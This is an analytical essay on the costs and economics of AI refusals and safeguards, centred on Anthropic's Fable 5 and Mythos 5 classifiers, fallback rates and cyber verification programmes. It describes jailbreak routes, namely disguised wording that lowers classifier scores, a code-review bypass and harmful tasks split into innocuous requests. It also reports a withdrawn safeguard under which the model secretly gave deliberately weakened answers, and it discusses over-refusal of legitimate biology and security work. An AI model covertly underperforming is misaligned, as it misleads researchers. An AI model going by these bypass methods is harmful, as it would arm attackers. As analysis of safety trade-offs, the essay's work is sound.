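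Mistaken refusals seem to annoy people more than justified ones, at least in an experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Adding up their published regression coefficients shows that, compared with a full answer, a direct refusal added 3.3 points of frustration for people in harmless roles and 2.4 for those in malicious ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals. But their regression has a separate term for whether the chatbot treated the motive correctly, and this term absorbs part of the effect on harmless users.

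Much of the annoyance depends on how a model refuses, and better wording costs a company very little. But nobody in the experiment had a real network to protect. For a security professional who needs a specific setting, a pleasant, vague answer is no more useful than a refusal, and it may take them longer to notice that something is missing.

Companies were making little use of partial answers when Zheng and colleagues tested nine models. The models gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal, and reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked them last. OpenAI's safe completions have since moved toward partial answers, though they can tell the user what the model is leaving out.

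### Whether people keep talking

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people did after a refusal rather than the opinions they expressed in ratings and votes. A company could test how refusals affect users' behavior by having its model randomly refuse some risky requests and answer others, but it would then have to answer requests it considers dangerous.

Kireyev's alternative uses the randomness in models' replies, which leads the same model to sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer it. In one case, two people sent identical requests for a gangster's speech to Vicuna-13b, an open model. The model refused one of them, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation. Kireyev compared many conversations with similar prompts in two public collections, adjusting statistically for each prompt's content and riskiness, and measured whether the user sent another message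 after the model's first reply.

The data covered 15 models, some of them in more than one group of conversations, and allowed a fairly precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and group. In seven of these, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who continued, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drops for the November 2023 and January 2024 versions were 13.4 and 9.8 points.

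Without the adjustments, refusals would have appeared to drive away many more users of some models. Users of Koala-13b, another open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but adjustment reduced the difference to 3 points, which was no longer statistically significant. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies.

The effect also depends on who is using the model. With GPT-4o, the drop after a refusal was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky prompts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, users in the risky sample seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, though the margin of error included zero. Many of these users were trying to get past the refusal. Of the messages they wrote after one, 78% repeated or escalated the request, and 17% used jailbreak tactics.

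Continuing a conversation is a poor measure of satisfaction, because someone may leave after getting a good answer or stay to argue with the safeguard. A user who leaves may also start a new conversation a minute later. Kireyev does not measure cancelled accounts, and he warns against applying his figures to consumer products because the people in both collections tend to be enthusiasts and testers.

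For longer-term losses, Kireyev cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues of a banking chatbot. About 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. This suggests people who give up do so quickly, but the figures leave out customers who had the same failures and stayed. A chatbot that misunderstands a question about a bank account may also annoy people differently from one that refuses to answer.

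### Specialists, business customers and rival models

None of these studies measures how biologists or security professionals react, although they probably get a large share of the mistaken refusals. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 0.05% of an ordinary user's questions and 10% of a biologist's. The ordinary user, who asks five questions a day, gets one mistaken refusal every 400 days, while the biologist, who asks 20, gets two every day. People's reactions to a single refusal are a poor guide to what the biologist will do after a month of them. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which concerns mental-health support, treats refusals as part of a continuing interaction, and this approach would also suit studies of specialists.

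Some business customers may want stricter models. A bank might pay extra for a chatbot that declines to write a rude poem about a politician, because a screenshot of the poem could spread. But like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, the bank is paying for consumer-grade robustness. A drug company's research department, by contrast, might pay extra for fewer refusals.

Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that major companies moderate their own chat websites more strictly than their APIs, which other businesses use to build products on a model. This suggests that fear of annoying consumers isn't the main limit on strictness. But it doesn't prove that business customers want weaker safeguards. They may prefer to add their own filters, and companies also have to consider children who use their public websites.

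Refusals can also send users to a competitor. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled how people choose between models, using votes from the website Pasch used, now called LMArena. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for people with risky prompts. The researchers estimate that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could shift the market towards proprietary models.

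A company that makes its models stricter on its own may lose users to more permissive rivals, but it would lose fewer if every rival had to do the same. A common standard could therefore reduce the number of users each company loses by making its models robust, even without technical progress, at least if the standard also covered open-source models. However, the market shares in this work come from choices on a free comparison site, where switching takes no effort and no one has to cancel a subscription.

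### The price of one false refusal

None of these studies estimates the dollar cost of one false refusal. Kireyev wrote in November 2026 that no one had previously measured even the effect on whether users disengage for any production model, and he reports his own results in percentage points of continued conversation.

The missing price matters because it can reverse the conclusion of the economic argument. In the earlier example, a stricter setting disturbed 100,000 harmless sessions a day, or 36.5 million a year, and prevented $10 million of expected harm a year, of which the firm bore 5%. If each disturbed session costs the firm less than about 1.4 cents, the firm gains from the stricter setting and needs no outside pressure to adopt it. If each costs more than about 27 cents, the setting costs society as a whole more than it saves. The firm rejects a safeguard worth having only if the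 price falls between these two figures.

If losing a customer costs the firm $100 in profit and false refusals cause no other loss, a price of 27 cents per false refusal means that about one in 365 drives a customer away. At 1.4 cents, about one in 7,300 does.

A company could try to measure this by comparing customers who get a false refusal with similar customers who don't. If 5% of customers cancel in a normal month, a standard rule for planning experiments gives the number needed in each group as roughly

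16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / d²,

where d is the increase in the share who cancel. Detecting one extra cancellation in 365 takes about 100,000 customers per group. Detecting one in 7,300 takes about 40 million. At 100,000 disturbed sessions a day, even if each belonged to a different customer, the company would need more than a year to collect the group that gets refusals.

A large company could find out whether false refusals cost it a lot of money, but would struggle to tell whether the cost is low enough to justify a stricter setting financially. It may have private data that narrow the range of estimates. Otherwise it has to rely on complaints, ratings and its staff's judgement, which makes it harder to argue that firms choose a level of strictness they have calculated to be best.

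The limits that companies set for themselves are the closest substitute for a measurement of how many refusals users will tolerate. For example, Anthropic's half-point cap on extra refusals in longer conversations reflects what the company thought its users would accept. A company that overestimates how many customers it would lose will stop improving its safeguards earlier than its own financial interest justifies. Better data on refusals could lead it to strengthen them without any new law or technique.

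## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with and without strict safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions at the same price. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with broad safeguard classifiers, which Anthropic knowingly set to block more than users would like. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 had no such cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

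According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have identical parameters, so any difference in what they will do comes from their safeguards. This makes the release the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much robustness reduces a model's usefulness. But independent testers couldn't use Mythos 5, so they counted Fable 5's fallbacks and checked how its scores changed when they treated each fallback as a failure.

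The model itself rarely refuses harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 reports that, in tests without the classifiers, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% and Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in 16 sensitive areas and seven languages. On Anthropic's chat site, where the company adds its own instructions before the user's message, Fable 5 refused 0.59%. Those instructions also reduced the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully from 3.1% to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore caused the far larger number of blocks that users complained about.

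### The safety margin in practice

In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't find | Block |
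| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin causes some mistaken blocks |

The margin makes disguises less useful. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and those above 80 are dangerous. If the threshold is 80, an attacker whose wording lowers a score by 15 points can get a request that would otherwise score 90 past the classifier. If the threshold is 60, the disguised request still scores 75, so the classifier blocks it. The same wording would get a request that would otherwise score 70 through, but that request was probably harmless. The drawback is that the lower threshold also blocks honest users' requests that score between 60 and 80.

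Anthropic calls such a success a minor jailbreak, and at the end of June it put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in this category. The argument is sound as long as attackers can't lower a score by more than the margin, but a new technique can suddenly let them do so.

At launch, Fable 5 made few distinctions among requests about biology and chemistry and handed most of them to Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons, but Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models could now do more of the scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy uses such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

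Anthropic accepted the wide margin, and the extra refusals that came with it, mainly to release the model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the month before launch, the company also doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

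A firm that stops improving robustness once its users are satisfied would not have done this, but the strong safeguards also served Anthropic's commercial interest. In April it had decided that an earlier model of this class was too dangerous for general release, and the safeguards allowed it to sell this one to the public. When a model has dangerous abilities, the developer's private return on robustness can include all the revenue from selling it to the public.

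Fable 5's safeguards resisted attack. One outside tester tried harmful cyber requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. A bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. According to SC Media, the testing firm Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards, but this took five days of work and custom software.

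Anthropic's Firefox test indicates how much exploit-writing ability the safeguards were blocking. Without them, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits for known flaws in 221 of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the model that answered in Fable 5's place, succeeded in 131. When the cyber classifiers trigger, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, so criminals and honest security testers both lose access to the stronger model's extra ability.

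### Why the fallback counts range from 5% to nearly 100%

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That is far more than the 0.05% of traffic that its narrower weapons classifiers refused. Outside testers found higher rates. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests.

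*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, also reported that the safeguards were triggered on about 35% of the long, multi-step tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. It cited the testing company Vals AI, which reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

These figures are compatible because they describe different requests. Most people don't ask a chatbot about viruses or hacking, while test designers favour difficult science. The rate can therefore be low across all sessions but nearly 100% on the blocked subjects.

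Longer tasks also give the classifiers more chances to trigger. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a fallback, a 40-step task has a 33% chance of at least one. The same classifier therefore affects a much larger share of tasks on Agents' Last Exam than of short chats, and it will interrupt more tasks as people give models longer jobs.

The way refusals are scored can also make a large difference to benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 account for the 37.6-point difference. If Opus 4.8 got about 93% of its questions right, the classifiers had diverted about 40% of the test to it. On the Vals Index, which averages tests of economically useful work, counting refusals as failures lowered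 the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The score that applied to a customer depended on how they used the model. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, so their users got the performance reflected in the 93.18% score. Businesses using the API got an outright refusal unless they had turned the fallback on, so 55.56% applied to those that hadn't. Reporting only the lower score exaggerates the loss for users of the apps, while reporting only the higher one hides it from view for businesses whose software stopped working.

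The fallback to Opus 4.8 removed most of the safeguards' effect on scores for ordinary test questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, about seven points above Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions for it. If Fable 5 would have had the same advantage on those questions as on the rest, the safeguards lowered its score by only about 0.7 points.

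On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that Opus 4.8 partly or wholly handled as a fallback, and 22.0% overall. The overall rate doesn't quite fit the 35% figure, since a 35% share of fallbacks would give about 21%. The two groups also contained different tasks, so the five-point gap between them isn't a clean measure of how much fallbacks lowered the pass rate.

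Specialists can be affected more than the averages suggest. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 routed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to the weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch but got a normal answer the next day.

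### Visible and hidden safeguards

One of Fable 5's safeguards was originally secret. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build powerful models that might lack comparable protection. When a user asked for help with work such as training a leading language model or designing AI chips, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. (The article appeared in November 2026 and presents the secret version as current, although Anthropic had dropped it in June.)

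Researchers objected strongly. A scientist comparing models could publish a wrong result without knowing that Fable 5 had performed below its ability. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is itself misaligned. Anthropic agreed to change this the evening after launch, and flagged requests now openly fall back to an Opus model.

Simon Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Hidden ones could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives. Anthropic apologised and called its choice the wrong trade-off, but it didn't withdraw the technical point. That point implies that a visible safeguard will flag more harmless requests, at least at first.

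A visible block gives attackers feedback. They can change a request one word at a time until it passes, so the company has to block a wide margin of requests around the forbidden subject. If the model instead gives a plausible answer that has been weakened without notice, attackers don't know whether to keep searching. Secrecy therefore reduces the number of false positives but makes each one worse, because honest users who don't know the answer was weakened can't rephrase the question, appeal or switch models. Secrecy may also fail once attackers learn to compare the answers with another model's.

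### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not demand a general shutdown. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

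Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind and applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and Fable 5 would have given an attacker nothing that weaker models didn't already offer. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude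 Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic, but there is a reasonable case for the order. Fable 5 has the same hacking ability as Mythos 5, so only the safeguards kept the public from using it, and somebody found a way past them within days. The government couldn't immediately know whether the method would also work on more dangerous requests. Anthropic said it wouldn't, but had a commercial interest in the model. The demonstration code also seems to count as exploit writing, which Anthropic lists among the things its classifiers should block.

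On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about the harm in this case, although it made the comparison with other models itself. Its argument is weaker about whether the government should have waited for that comparison. A ban on foreign nationals was also poorly matched to the risk, since a criminal with American citizenship could have kept access under the directive.

To restore access, Anthropic trained another classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more. The company made the model somewhat less useful to stop behaviour it considered routine defensive work.

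This fits the claim that later gains in robustness cost more and prevent less harm. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, had examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic still benefited greatly from the change, because it helped end a suspension of nearly three weeks.

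Anthropic and its partners responded by drafting a scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks by how much they add to the attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what other tools provide is normally rated zero, whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding would get that rating if Anthropic's comparison is right. The Frontier Model Forum followed with its draft rating scale in November 2026. A shared scale could make official reactions more proportionate, which would give firms less reason to block harmless work to avoid a suspension.

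### Three ways to reduce false positives

In August and September 2026, Anthropic announced large reductions in the number of blocked requests. Better detection, a smaller safety margin and a looser policy can each reduce that number, but they affect safety differently.

Better detection separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. A smaller margin raises the threshold for blocking without changing the classifier's accuracy, so more requests of both kinds pass. A looser policy allows a kind of request that was previously forbidden.

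In this invented example, a coding assistant receives 100 requests a day to write exploits, 400 to search source code for vulnerabilities, and a great many ordinary coding requests. The original policy forbids both exploits and vulnerability searches.

| | Exploits blocked | Searches blocked | Ordinary requests blocked | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 95 | 400 | 505 | 1,000 |
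| Better detection | 95 | 400 | 105 | 600 |
| Smaller margin | 80 | 330 | 190 | 600 |
| Looser policy | 95 | 0 | 505 | 600 |

Each change reduces the number of blocks by 40%, so a company could truthfully announce the same improvement in all three cases. Better detection allows 400 more ordinary requests to be answered without letting through any more harmful ones. The smaller margin raises the number of exploit requests that get through from 5 to 20. The looser policy doesn't help ordinary programmers, and its effect on safety depends on how many of the 400 searches came from attackers.

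Only better detection is clear evidence that the cost of robustness is falling. A smaller margin chooses a different point on the same trade-off, and a looser policy changes what the company is trying to prevent. Loosening the policy can still be right, for instance when freely available models can already do the same task.

### Biology in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with school biology. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical work.

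Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure medicine that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Questions from such a project can look the same as questions from someone who wants to poison people.

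The main policy on dual-use research therefore didn't change. Anthropic had always considered most of the newly allowed requests harmless and had blocked them to save time. The company says the margin is narrower and the classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Within two months of launch, a careful rewrite of the rules and some retraining had removed most of the biology fallbacks, so those fallbacks were due to the method used. The remaining blocks on professional research are closer to being unavoidable because the requests are dual-use, at least until the company knows who is asking.

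### Cybersecurity in September

Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in cyber false positives. Anthropic, as quoted by Logan Kelly on the blog of the software company Waxell, promises users of its coding tool Claude Code about 60% fewer interventions per session. The two claims differ because an intervention can be a correct block as well as a mistaken one.

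The policy had also changed. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but searches of compiled programs remain blocked because attackers, who often lack the source code, use them more. Under the July rules, Fable 5 was supposed to allow many searches for flaws that other models could find and block searches for flaws that only it could find. The September change therefore mostly removed a safety margin for the easy flaws but loosened the policy for the hardest ones.

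The change also reversed much of what Anthropic had done after the suspension. In June, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find flaws in source code, and Anthropic had trained a classifier to block this. Two months later, Anthropic allowed all users to run such searches. When Gray Swan's automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, Anthropic counted this as permitted use. Some of the extra coding refusals in July therefore came from a rule that Anthropic soon dropped.

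Only part of the reduction came from allowing these searches. In a sample of purely defensive sessions from earlier models' traffic, such as secure coding, fixing known flaws and responding to attacks, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less work than Fable 5's, although the July rules had already permitted it. Better detection may be one reason, but Anthropic also partly credits the new policy, probably because a request to fix a bug is now less similar to anything the classifier has to block.

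A deliberately smaller margin seems a less likely explanation. Anthropic writes that it chose a wider margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and that Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than Opus 5's. But it doesn't give the widths, and it may mean wider than Opus 5's margin rather than Fable 5's.

Outside tests confirm that refusals fell, though unevenly. On GlobeBench, Fable 5.1 refused about half as many items as Fable 5. But Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that refusals were still frequent on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity. On SRE Bench, one of its tests, 195 of 262 tasks fell back to an Opus model. The score was 22.9% with the fallback and 10.7% without it. This implies that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), while only 32 of the 195 fallback tasks succeeded (16%). The fallback tasks may have been harder, but the loss from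 diverting them could be much larger than on multiple-choice science questions.

### Whether the safeguards now miss more harm

Outsiders can't tell whether these reductions made the model less safe without knowing what share of harmful requests got through before and after each change. Anthropic's biology announcement doesn't give those figures and reports only that the company verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

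There is more evidence for the cyber classifiers. They flagged essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's own test set. With scores that close to the maximum, the test can't show whether a new version is slightly worse than the old one, and a fixed set of examples is a poor measure of resistance to attackers who adapt. Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker, which could call the model up to 400 times per task and could go back and try another approach after each block. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5.

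External testers had little success attacking Fable 5.1. In about 74 hours and 6,500 requests, Trajectory Labs did not produce a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's attacker obtained useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both dual-use. These results suggest that Anthropic reduced false positives without a large loss of protection against uses it still forbids. They don't measure how often harmful requests succeed in real traffic, which is hard for any company to know because it can't count the attacks it fails to notice.

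The classifiers also can't prevent some attacks that are split into innocuous-looking requests, as Trajectory Labs' closest approaches show. In ten sessions, its testers made requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never told Fable 5.1 the overall aim. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Glukhov and colleagues analysed this kind of divided task. Anthropic argues that weaker models could probably have done as much without Fable 5.1's help.

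Biologists still faced many false positives in September. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, found that Fable 5.1 refused many biology tasks, including harmless ones. On most of LatchBio's tests, the majority of refusals came after the model had started the analysis. It had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens by then. Late refusals waste computing and the user's time, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model to avoid losing the work.

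The only evidence of customers leaving is anecdotal. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when customers use several models, and he did not say how many had moved.

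## Which risks companies guard against, and who bears the cost

Anthropic put Fable 5's widest safety margins around biology and hacking, and other leading companies concentrate their strongest defences on a few kinds of misuse. Companies check who their customers are and record what those customers do, so that they can keep these defences while refusing fewer honest requests. These measures shift part of the burden to security staff, small developers and customers with confidential data.

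### Strong defences for a few subjects

As AISI's tests showed, the same model can take far longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms. Davies notes that this can confuse outsiders. A model may look very robust in its system card, the safety report that a company publishes with it, yet people may quickly post toxic output from it online. The system card and the posts can both be accurate because they concern different requests.

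A support article, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, lists four subjects on which classifiers divert or block requests to Claude Opus 5.5:

| Subject | Examples | What happens | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Writing exploits, penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Biology | Dual-use questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
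| Building leading language models | Low-level code for certain AI chips | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Distillation (training another model on Claude's output) | Asking Claude to copy out its reasoning | No model answers | Yes |

Election interference, which Anthropic also forbids, isn't on the list, so protection against it presumably depends on refusal training, monitoring and bans.

Anthropic charges for some refusals so that coordinated attacks on its safeguards are more expensive. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens would cost 2 cents, and 10,000 such attempts would cost $200. That wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker, and a biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier also pays. Anthropic limits the charge to the subjects where its false positive rates are lowest, so security professionals don't pay for requests blocked before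 the answer begins.

Companies also differ in how well their models resist jailbreaks. Davies said in December 2025 that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. He did not name the providers. In its test, FAR.AI cheaply found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On chemical weapons, Google's model also did worse than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's November figures. Neither FAR.AI's test nor GAO's covered a model from Meta.

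A company can run classifiers on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the parameters of an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out and train away the model's refusals. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models against attackers with this kind of access. With current methods, an open-weight developer that wants to prevent determined misuse has to keep the dangerous ability out of the model or not release the model.

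### Profit, policy and government pressure

Of the four subjects on Anthropic's list, distillation is the easiest to explain by profit. A rival that trains its model on Claude's output can copy some of Claude's abilities cheaply, and Anthropic bears much of the loss. In the economic model, this means s is high and the firm should defend itself well. Anthropic also accepts some inconvenience to customers. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, and a few customers will eventually have to adjust their software. Anthropic also gives a safety reason, that someone could release the copied abilities without safeguards.

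Customer demand explains the biology safeguards less well. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 serve the same kinds of customers, but only Opus 5.5 diverts dual-use biology questions. Anthropic attributes this to the newer model's greater ability in biology. OpenAI does something similar in cybersecurity. Security professionals who pass its basic check get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the newer GPT-6.1 Sol or the more powerful Astra. If a company based its safeguards only on what customers would tolerate, it would have no reason to tighten them when a model becomes more capable.

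The pattern fits the companies' written safety policies, which tie safeguards to measured abilities. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the next risk tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy, found that it hadn't, and kept the safeguards it had applied to Mythos 5. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar scale, on which GPT-5.6 Sol rates "High" but not "Critical" for cybersecurity. These policies aren't enough to establish the companies' motives, however. A more capable model also exposes its maker to larger lawsuits and a greater risk of suspension, so a firm interested only in profit might write much the same policy.

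Government pressure had a clear effect on some decisions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned from suspension with a classifier aimed at the jailbreak that had prompted the export controls. The US government also helped develop Anthropic's access programme for biologists, and it helps review applications for the company's highest level of cyber access. But the suspension can't be the reason for Fable 5's broad safeguards, because the model already had them at launch.

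The four companies in FAR.AI's test work under similar laws, so government pressure also explains little of the gap between them. Differences in policy, conviction or skill may explain part of it.

### Checking who is asking

To refuse fewer honest people with dual-use requests, a company has to learn more about who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI do this for security work through the Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak, respectively. The table summarises Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

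| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
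| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking repairs | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations |

The difference between tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Daybreak Red that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

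Daybreak Blue removes the separate checks around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves its refusal training in place. That training alone stopped nearly all of these requests, so OpenAI had to train another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to serve the people it had approved. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the ordinary defensive work OpenAI designed it for. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter and less detailed reports.

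Daybreak gives individuals little help with OpenAI's strongest models. Only Red reduces refusals on Astra, and individuals can't apply for Red. An independent researcher who has proved her identity therefore faces the same safeguards on Astra as someone who hasn't, although OpenAI is working on extending lighter safeguards to Blue. Anthropic is more generous to individuals, because Defense Access is open to them and includes its Mythos models.

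A company can also limit what customers can do with a model instead of checking each customer. Claude Security, for example, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the verification programme. Anthropic also lets approved companies sell defensive tools built on its models if the tools' users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Narrow tools like these give attackers few ways to jailbreak the model, but they don't help defenders whose problems the designers didn't foresee.

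### What applicants pay

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but by early December 2026 high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access. A penetration-testing firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems needs a second approval, which takes about another week. Firms that qualify for a lower tier can use that tier while they wait.

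The security requirements are also demanding. Red Team Access requires an organisation to have phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue must buy a physical security key, prove their identity and give up password logins. These rules make sense because an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

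Many of the costs are fixed, so they weigh more heavily on small firms. Suppose an application and the necessary changes to a company's systems take $15,000 of staff time. That is $200 per tester for a team of 75, but $7,500 per tester for a team of two. Some people can't qualify at all. A testing firm can prove its competence with, for example, an industry accreditation or credit for a recently catalogued vulnerability. Without such proof, it needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, which excludes a consultant working alone.

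In an angry blog post, *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, a software engineer who works outside security, describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting days for approval, handing over his identity document and losing any exemption from data retention. Instead, he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

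His complaint about retention is only partly right, since organisations with a retention exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it within the programme. Anthropic also says that nobody needs approval to patch known flaws. But he wanted to test whether published exploits would work against his service, which is close to what the classifiers block. His purpose was honest and his task was modest, but he had no security team to apply on his behalf.

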